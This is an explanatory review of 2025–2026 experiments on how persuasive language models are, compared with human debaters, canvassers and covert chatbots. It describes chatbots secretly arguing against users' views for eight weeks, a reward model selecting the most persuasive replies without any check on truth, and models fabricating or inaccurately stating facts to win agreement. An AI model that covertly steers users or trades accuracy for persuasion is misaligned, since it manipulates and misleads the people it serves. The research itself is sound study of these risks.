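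In a simpler analysis on the original scale, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent than people who debated a human (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60). That is 9% of the scale's full range. Because the comparison group also debated, this is the difference between the two kinds of opponent, not the total persuasive effect of debating GPT-4.

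### What the personal data added

Without personal data, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over the human debaters. The interval ranges from slightly worse than the humans to a good deal better, so the result doesn't show that they were equal.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the paper's original conclusion that personal data improved GPT-4's results, after finding a calculation error. When they directly compared GPT-4 with and without the data, the odds were 48.7% higher with it, but the interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%. The difference between the two versions could therefore be due to chance, even though only one of them clearly beat the humans. Larger experiments have found only a small average benefit from personalisation.

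GPT-4 wrote in much the same style whether or not it had the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that if the data helped, it did so by changing which issues GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 used more logical and analytical language than the human debaters, who told more stories and wrote more readable texts.

About three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents recognised that they were debating an AI. People who believed their opponent was an AI, rightly or wrongly, moved further towards that opponent's position. Perhaps losing an argument to a machine is less embarrassing, or people took well-written arguments as a sign of AI. Adjusting for these beliefs lowered the main result only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2% higher odds.

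GPT-4 with personal data no longer had a clear advantage on topics where people hold strong opinions (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%). This is poor evidence that strong opinions make people harder to persuade, because only a third of the debates were on these topics.

The human debaters weren't a very demanding comparison, and elite debaters are a much harder test. They were online workers typing under time limits, and many had to defend positions they didn't hold. Lack of conviction doesn't seem to explain their results, since GPT-4 with personal data kept its advantage when the researchers counted only opponents who agreed with their assigned side. The time limits may have mattered more, especially for people who had to read someone's personal data and decide how to use it.

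### How opinions move during a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a proposition, from 0 to 100, after every message from the persuader. This shows when people changed their minds, which ratings taken only before and after a debate don't show. The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued for the proposition if the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

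The main comparison involved 171 people:

| Group | People | Subject of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | A neutral question, such as whether dogs are better than cats |
| Text, standard topics | 32 | A proposition from the GPT-4 debates, such as "Social media are making people stupid" |
| Text, personal topics | 106 | A decision in the participant's own life, such as whether to leave a stressful job |
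| Speech | 24 | A proposition from the GPT-4 debates, discussed aloud with a transcript on the screen |

Conversations about personal topics lasted two to ten turns, and the others lasted four. In all three persuasion groups, opinions moved further towards GPT-5's side than in the control group, and the differences were larger than chance would usually produce. But the control group of nine was very small, and the researchers gathered some of the groups at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment still suggests that GPT-5 can persuade people aloud and on questions that matter to them personally, though it doesn't show whether speech works better than text.

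The researchers used a clustering program to sort 84 records into two groups by how opinions moved. The 44 people in one group moved an average of about 4 points toward GPT-5's side, while the 40 in the other moved about 44 points. The average for all 84 would be roughly 23 points, which describes neither group well.

The people whose opinions shifted a lot did so early, then drifted part of the way back and settled. This suggests that the first messages do most of the persuading, which would fit with Lai's small test, in which the second half of a debate between models did not measurably improve the quality of the arguments.

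The result could have less interesting explanations. Someone who has already moved 40 points has less room to move further, and people who have to give a number after every message may want to seem consistent. A clustering program will also divide almost any set of records into groups, so finding two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues say that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that they would need more data to detect finer patterns.

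They also had a model label GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In the standard text group, people who received more appeals to authority were less persuaded. The result was barely significant with 32 people, but the researchers found the same pattern in the GPT-4 debates, which had far more participants. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear relationship with persuasion in either set of debates. These are correlations, and GPT-5 may have appealed to authority more often when a conversation was already going badly.

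### Simulated opponents are poor substitutes for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers test persuasive models on other models that simulate people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues checked whether these simulated opponents react as people do. They designed one persuader to be useless. At every turn it only stated that the proposition was true, or that it was false, without giving reasons.

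When an ordinary language model played the person being persuaded, the useless persuader ranked second of six, ahead of all but one of the serious competitors (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). It ranked first when the simulated person also received a description of how different beliefs about the topic relate to one another.

The researchers then built a simulated person that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. For the claim that social media make people stupid, the record might include the belief that short videos reduce attention span. After each message, the program identifies which beliefs the arguments affect and adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs. A language model then writes the reply. Against this opponent, the useless persuader correctly ranked last.

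That is an improvement, but the evidence for it is modest. A model rated the new simulation's behaviour about as humanlike as that of real participants. But the simulation was only slightly better than the ordinary language models at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change. For now, a persuader's success against a simulated opponent is weak evidence of how it would do against a person.

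### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a survey experiment with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard political campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But participants in a survey experiment generally do what the researchers ask, while someone using a chatbot at home can ignore its opinions or never bring up politics.

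Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

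| Treatment | Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a question with two possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread. If it were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the covert chatbot would have moved people by less than 1 point and the open conversation by 9. The last column shows roughly how many more people in every 100 would choose the chatbot's side. The open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the covert chatbot on one measure and 21 times on the other.

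The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions. The effect of the open conversation is far too large to be due to chance.

The most likely reason a single conversation had a much larger effect than eight weeks with the covert chatbot is that the covert chatbot seldom had the chance to argue. It could do so only when the economic policy came up, and people mostly use chatbots for other things. The result is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never raised the subject. If only one person in ten raised it, and the chatbot moved those people by 10 points, the group average would be 1 point, the same as if it had moved everyone by 1 point.

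A covert chatbot also has to argue gently. If someone asks for help with a household budget, it can slip in a remark about economic policy, but if it keeps returning to the subject, the person may notice that it is trying to persuade them. In an open conversation, the chatbot can ask what the person thinks, answer their objections and stay on the subject. Timing may also have favored the open conversation, which came after the eight weeks, while arguments from the second week had time to fade.

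The covert chatbot was probably weak for some reason other than its secrecy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 UK policy positions in which some participants saw a notice before the chat that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive. If that holds more generally, hiding its purpose should have helped the covert chatbot, but it still had almost no effect.

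Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) had reached a similar view a week earlier in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use highly persuasive models, yet there is no evidence that these models are changing opinions outside experiments. This lack of evidence is weaker support than the field experiment, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. The field experiment had a comparison group, and the researchers knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

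Still, it tested one kind of influence on one economic policy. Some people go to a chatbot to argue about politics, and for them the 21-point result may be the better estimate. A 1-point shift, if real, could also decide a close election if a widely used chatbot produced it in millions of people.

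## How models compare with expert human persuaders

In most experiments comparing models with people, the people weren't persuasion specialists. According to Tadepalli's summary, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that models were on average about as persuasive as humans, but results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message.

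In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, whose job is to win support or donations from strangers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data. A revision in November 2026 renamed the paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and added a follow-up survey.

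The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They used the text chats described earlier, which had a median of six turns, and included a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a model or a human.

The persuading models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the two Claude models were the strongest. All six had instructions to persuade with information, the approach that had worked best when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 76,977 people. None is among the strongest models of late 2026.

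### How the humans prepared

| Group | People | Hourly pay | Top prize | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | £1,000 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £1,000 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations |
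| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | £1,000 | In total, about 6 weeks' notice, 16 paid hours and 25 conversations |

The selected laypeople came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. Roughly the top tenth of them went on to the main experiment.

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human groups had to argue the same ones.

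Selected laypeople and debaters had good reason to try, because they earned a further bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. A debater who matched the models would have earned £15, and the average was about £8.50. However, the debaters' practice conversations were less useful than they could have been, because they gave no feedback on how persuasive the debaters had been.

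### The models' lead in political conversations

The models beat every group:

| Human group | Humans' persuasive effect | Models' lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |

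The effect and the lead in each row add up to about 12.9 points, which is the models' own effect. The models' lead over elite debaters is larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random online workers. Years of competitive debating seem to help only a little in this kind of conversation.

The paper also reports that the models led elite debaters by 6.0 points. Both figures are correct. The 4.6-point lead is based on the models' average across all three opinion experiments, while the 6.0-point lead is based only on their results in the first experiment, in which those debaters took part. The models apparently did better in that experiment than on average.

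A few people might match the models even if the average persuader doesn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater with 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models. The researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which is sensible because many persuaders had only about ten conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates beat the models by the usual statistical test, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the models.

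The models led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among participants who started out disagreeing. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 for someone three-quarters of the way up. People who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less).

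In the first two experiments, participants with human partners dropped out more often, which could have biased the results. But only about 5% of participants dropped out overall, and the models stayed ahead even under worst-case assumptions about those who did.

### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each had persuaded the participant, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

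After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5 claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The models' lead narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points. Only about half of that change can come from the debaters' improvement, and the rest seems to come from the models doing slightly worse in the second experiment. Eight hours is very little training by the standards of competitive debating, so the result shows that the gap doesn't close quickly, but not whether people could learn to close it over years.

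### Holding the models to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Over six turns, that comes to about 1,760 words from a model and 320 from a debater.

The second experiment therefore included constrained models, which had to write at about the debaters' length and wait about as long before replying, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose, but the length wasn't, because models asked for 51 words kept writing too many or too few. The researchers dealt with this by changing the requested length every day:

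requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The next request is for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model averages 45 words from then on, its final average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51.

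Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The unconstrained models beat the constrained ones by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

The researchers chose at random which participants talked to a constrained model, so the limits almost certainly caused the drop. But they imposed both limits together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from shorter messages and how much from the wait. Separating the two effects would require testing a model that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones immediately.

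The tie also means that, per word, these models argued about as persuasively as very good human debaters. They won because they could say more than five times as much in the same number of turns.

### Were the extra claims responsible?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the longer messages worked because they contained more facts. The unconstrained models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained ones made about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation fairly well. Constraining the models lowered ratings by about 12 points each for argument strength and for how much participants had learned, but by only 6 or 7 points for enjoyment and for feeling understood. The constrained models also seemed more human.

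Across the human and model persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in a further analysis, no clear difference remained between models and humans.

This is weaker evidence than the test with constrained models, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. A longer message also has room for more examples, more explanation and fuller answers to objections. The 89% describes a small set of averages, which tend to fit a trend much more closely than individual conversations do.

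The number of claims doesn't explain the coached debaters' results very well either. They made between 4 and 5 claims per conversation and did as well as constrained models that made 12. The debaters presumably made up for having fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding more closely to what the participant had said.

Chen and colleagues found that telling a model to use more information doesn't always make it more persuasive. They gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or the instruction that had worked so well in the 2025 study, which told models to use information. The information instruction lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

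The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the number of all claims (R² of 0.75 against 0.89). With so few averages to compare, I wouldn't read much into the exact difference, but it gives no sign that participants discounted false claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims, since the correlation between inaccuracy and suspicion, mentioned earlier, was 0.05. Some models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

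### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether the models' lead extends to what people do. This was far from certain because, in the earlier experiments on political action, AI's effect on support for a petition was almost unrelated to its effect on signing it.

Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, or had a conversation about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

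Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. That makes Claude nearly three times as effective, but the ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is more reliable (interval 6.4 to 15.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and donors gave more.

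Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The largest difference was in helping people form a definite plan to give.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account, as canvassers often ask people to do. The experiment also had no constrained version of Claude, so we can't tell whether length and speed explain this lead too.

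### What remained after several months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to answer the same questions again. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at the follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

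In a follow-up survey months later, most of the effect had disappeared, and the models' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and the people who responded may differ from those who didn't. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the effect on how much they gave was no longer detectable.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models talk to people about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and about a ballot measure in Massachusetts. More of the effect persisted than in the later study, but after a shorter delay: about a third remained more than a month later. The topics and participants were different, but the two results together suggest that opinions return most of the way to where they started over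 a few months.

A fading effect can still matter if the conversation takes place the day before a vote. These participants had only a few conversations each, so the effect of talking to a persuasive model every week is unclear.

### Does typing favour the machine?

A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. People speak several times faster. A model can't make much use of its speed in a spoken conversation, because nobody could follow speech that fast. If length and speed explain the models' lead in text, that lead should be smaller in speech.

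The chat software also slowed the humans down. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, so even a debater with sixteen hours of preparation had to type out every fact. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but a real campaigner would probably have a file of ready answers. Text chat was also unfamiliar to the canvassers, who normally talk to people face to face.

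Models can persuade people in spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people either record their own views on feminism or discuss it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version of the model was told to maintain that feminism hasn't gone far enough, and another that it has gone too far, but neither was told to persuade. Compared with people who only recorded their views, those who talked to the first version moved 0.96 points towards its position on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who talked to the second moved 0.38 points towards its position. The conversations averaged about 1,300 words, counting both sides, which is fewer than a model alone wrote in a typical text conversation with Hackenburg's participants.

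But that experiment had no human persuaders, and neither did the small spoken test by Moore and colleagues. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which AI agents tried to persuade 4,300 people by phone, but it compared male-sounding voices with female-sounding ones. These experiments show that models can still persuade people when they speak, but they don't show whether the models would still beat an expert.

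Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that speech might help the humans less than expected. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and careful, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

### The debaters' case

Competitive debaters have a different objection, that the experiments didn't involve debating. Participants had opinions but no side to defend, and nobody had the job of attacking the persuader's claims. In a tournament, both sides prepare without the internet and speak for the same length of time, and a trained judge has to give reasons for the decision. Delivery and teamwork also count. Debaters can also point out that Natarajan won over more of the audience than Project Debater in 2019 while using fewer facts.

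I think they are right about what the experiments measured. Equal speaking time would remove most of the models' advantage here, and results have been much closer under more equal conditions. The constrained models tied with coached debaters, and Llama 3.1 won about half the verdicts when Belluzzo and colleagues tested it in formal debates. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might well do better.

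The complaint matters less to someone worried about chatbots in politics, because a campaign has no reason to make its chatbot write short messages or wait 92 seconds before replying. These experiments show whether the chatbot is more persuasive in text conversations, which is a separate question from whether it is the better debater.

### Paid strangers

The participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to a conversation. Tadepalli calls this persuasion on easy mode, because people outside experiments rarely volunteer their attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or roughly two or three of every thousand voters targeted. No comparable figure exists for human texters, who may not have done much better.

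The humans and the models talked to the same kind of paid stranger, but the payment could still have affected who was ahead as well as the size of the effects. Paid participants have a reason to read six replies of nearly 300 words each, while someone who gets them unasked on a phone may stop after the first. Since the models' lead depended on those long replies, it could be a good deal smaller among people who are free to ignore them.

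The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and patients, where trust can make messages unusually effective. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested.

Cost may matter as much as skill. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) cites two other survey experiments, which estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The same research found that traditional methods are still easier to scale.

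## How the number and accuracy of claims affect persuasion

The models that beat the expert persuaders were told to use facts, because that instruction had worked best of the eight tested in an earlier study. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Outside a control group, most participants talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

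Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than its message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more than its message did. The paper reports these as gains of 41% and 52%, but it also gives the effect of GPT-4o's message as 6.1 points, which would make the first gain 48%. A model can say much more in seven turns than in 200 words, so the advantage may come from the extra material as much as from the back-and-forth.

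### Eight instructions for a persuader

In each conversation, the software picked one of eight instructions at random. The basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The others told it to:

- give plenty of facts and evidence
- tell stories
- draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing
- connect the position to the person's moral values
- show that other people agree
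- use the rhetoric of parliamentary debates
- choose freely among all of these.

The information instruction produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% larger than the basic instruction's 8.34. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Instructions to use deep canvassing or moral appeals did worse than giving the model no strategy.

GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. The information instruction always produced the most. It would have been simpler to check whether people who heard more claims changed their minds more, but the answer could mislead. Curious people may ask more questions, hear more claims in reply and also be easier to persuade, in which case claims and persuasion would rise together even if the claims did nothing. Because the software assigned instructions at random, curious people were about equally common under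 each. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared the averages for the eight instructions, and fitted a line:

average final agreement = starting level for that set of conversations + 0.30 × average number of claims

An instruction that produced ten more claims per conversation was associated with about 3 points more agreement. The 95% interval for the slope is 0.23 to 0.38 points per claim.

This is good evidence that the instructions changed how persuasive the models were. But as in the experiments with expert persuaders, nobody varied the number of claims alone, so the formula's estimate of the claims' effect also includes the effects of anything else the instructions changed, such as the length or confidence of the messages.

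The results for individual models in the third experiment also make the pattern less clear. Each cell gives the average under the other seven instructions, followed by the result under the information instruction.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
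| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

Every model made more claims and was more persuasive when told to use information. But Grok-3 made over three times as many claims as the older GPT-4o and was only 1.4 points more persuasive. With the information instruction, GPT-4.5 gained about 0.36 points per extra claim and Grok-3 gained about 0.13. Grok-3 may have chosen its facts badly, or people may stop absorbing facts before the thirty-fifth claim. Either way, the 0.30 figure is an average, and the gain from any one claim can be higher or lower. In the later GPT-4.1 experiment described above, the same instruction made the model less persuasive.

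The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training, instruction and personal data. It accounted for 75% among models that their developers had fully trained for conversation.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to persuade. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

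The other method used a reward model, a model trained to score another model's output. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had argued about politics, together with the opinions people reported afterwards.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation up to any point, how persuaded the person would end up.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment).
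4. The reward model scored each candidate, and the software sent the participant the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the process began again with the longer transcript.

In a conversation about free buses, one candidate reply might praise cleaner air in general terms while another gives passenger figures from a particular city. If replies with figures had tended to persuade people in the past, the reward model would probably choose the second, and nothing in the process would check whether its figures were right.

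The method can only choose among the replies it gets, so it works best when they differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The predicted gain is therefore 1.6 points when the standard deviation is 1 point, but only half a point when it is 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the reward model helped commercial models less than open ones because commercial models may write more uniform replies.

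These are the gains from each change they tested:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, with two Llama 3.1 models | 2.32 |
| Information instruction instead of the basic one | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
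| Imitating persuasive conversations, with two Llama 3.1 models | 0.26 |

The figure for training computation comes from a trend across 17 models. The trend was slightly steeper, at 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. At that rate, matching the reward model's 2.32 points would take about 18 times as much computation (10^(2.32 / 1.83)). In the study's first version, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from about 6 points to 9 with the reward model. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

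Among commercial models, size showed no clear relationship with persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. But the developers trained these models in different and undisclosed ways, and outsiders can only estimate their sizes, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. It is also unclear what OpenAI changed in GPT-4o to make it so much more persuasive.

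Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the instructions, training models on conversations that included personal data, and giving the data to the reward model. None added more than 1 point on average, which fits the uncertain benefit of personal data in the GPT-4 debates. One likely reason is that people explain themselves during a conversation anyway, so personal data only gives the model information about them earlier.

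To estimate how persuasive all the methods could be together, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the combination of methods used in each. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The average for all conversations was 9.4 points.

### How accurate the claims were

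A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. This threshold is lenient because a claim that is only slightly more right than wrong passes. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average ratings correlated well with the model's (r = 0.84). All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method worked on Grok-3 or GPT-4.5.

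Among the models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, larger ones were more accurate, but commercial models didn't follow this pattern. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama. The error rate of the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 points lower. The comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact figures, because GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o scored 7 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, which suggests that something in the set-up had changed.

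Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy, but the size of the loss varied widely. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points, while the reward model lowered it by 2.2 points in the Llama models. The information instruction lowered it for all four models in the table above, by far the most for Grok-3.

A lower share of accurate claims can still mean more true ones. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o:

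- under the information instruction, 27.8 × 0.62 ≈ 17 accurate claims and 11 inaccurate ones
- under the other instructions, 9.4 × 0.78 ≈ 7 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones.

People heard more than twice as many true claims and about five times as many false ones. The same calculation for Grok-3 suggests that only about three in ten of the additional claims were accurate.

The false claims may have made the models more persuasive, or the models may simply have produced them alongside the true ones. To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama 3.1 model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate analysis found that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

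Both results suggest that false claims are a by-product. However, the fabrication experiment was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The experiment does not rule out that a model that lied freely and skilfully might be more persuasive.

A model can be more accurate without being less persuasive. Under the information instruction, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o, though it made fewer claims and was 10 points more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. Nobody in this study trained a model to be both persuasive and accurate, which would be the obvious next step.

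### Whether the models knew better

A model that falsely claims free buses doubled passenger numbers in some city may have the wrong figure. But if it gives the right figure when asked a plain question and the wrong one when told to persuade, it has the knowledge, in the practical sense that it can answer correctly, and makes a false claim anyway.

To test whether a false claim came from ignorance, researchers can turn it into a neutral question and ask the same model several times in a new conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't do this, so their results can't show how many of the false claims came from ignorance.

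An instruction can't remove knowledge from a model, so when GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 78% to 62%, the cause must be its choice of claims. But the drop doesn't show that it knew the false claims were false. A model asked for a great many facts may run out of ones it knows well and move on to obscure ones that it gets wrong. In that case, it doesn't know that those claims are false, but it is still at fault for continuing to make claims.

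The reward model selects among the persuading model's replies without changing that model. If an invented statistic scores well, the software sends it, even if neither model represented it as false. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) compares the by-product explanation to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speaking without regard to truth. That describes the selection step exactly, because the reward model was trained only for persuasion. It is much harder to tell whether it also describes what happens inside GPT-4o when it argues for a policy.

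### Arguing for candidates

Telling a model to be truthful doesn't solve the problem. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the study by Lin and colleagues mentioned earlier, models argued for one of the two leading candidates in a US, Canadian or Polish election. They changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, according to Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

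Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* attributes the uneven inaccuracies to imbalances in what the models "know", since the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is a reasonable guess, but other explanations fit too. A model has to defend whatever its candidate says, so it will repeat more errors if that candidate's own claims are less accurate. The finding also depends on the fact-checkers being equally strict with both sides.

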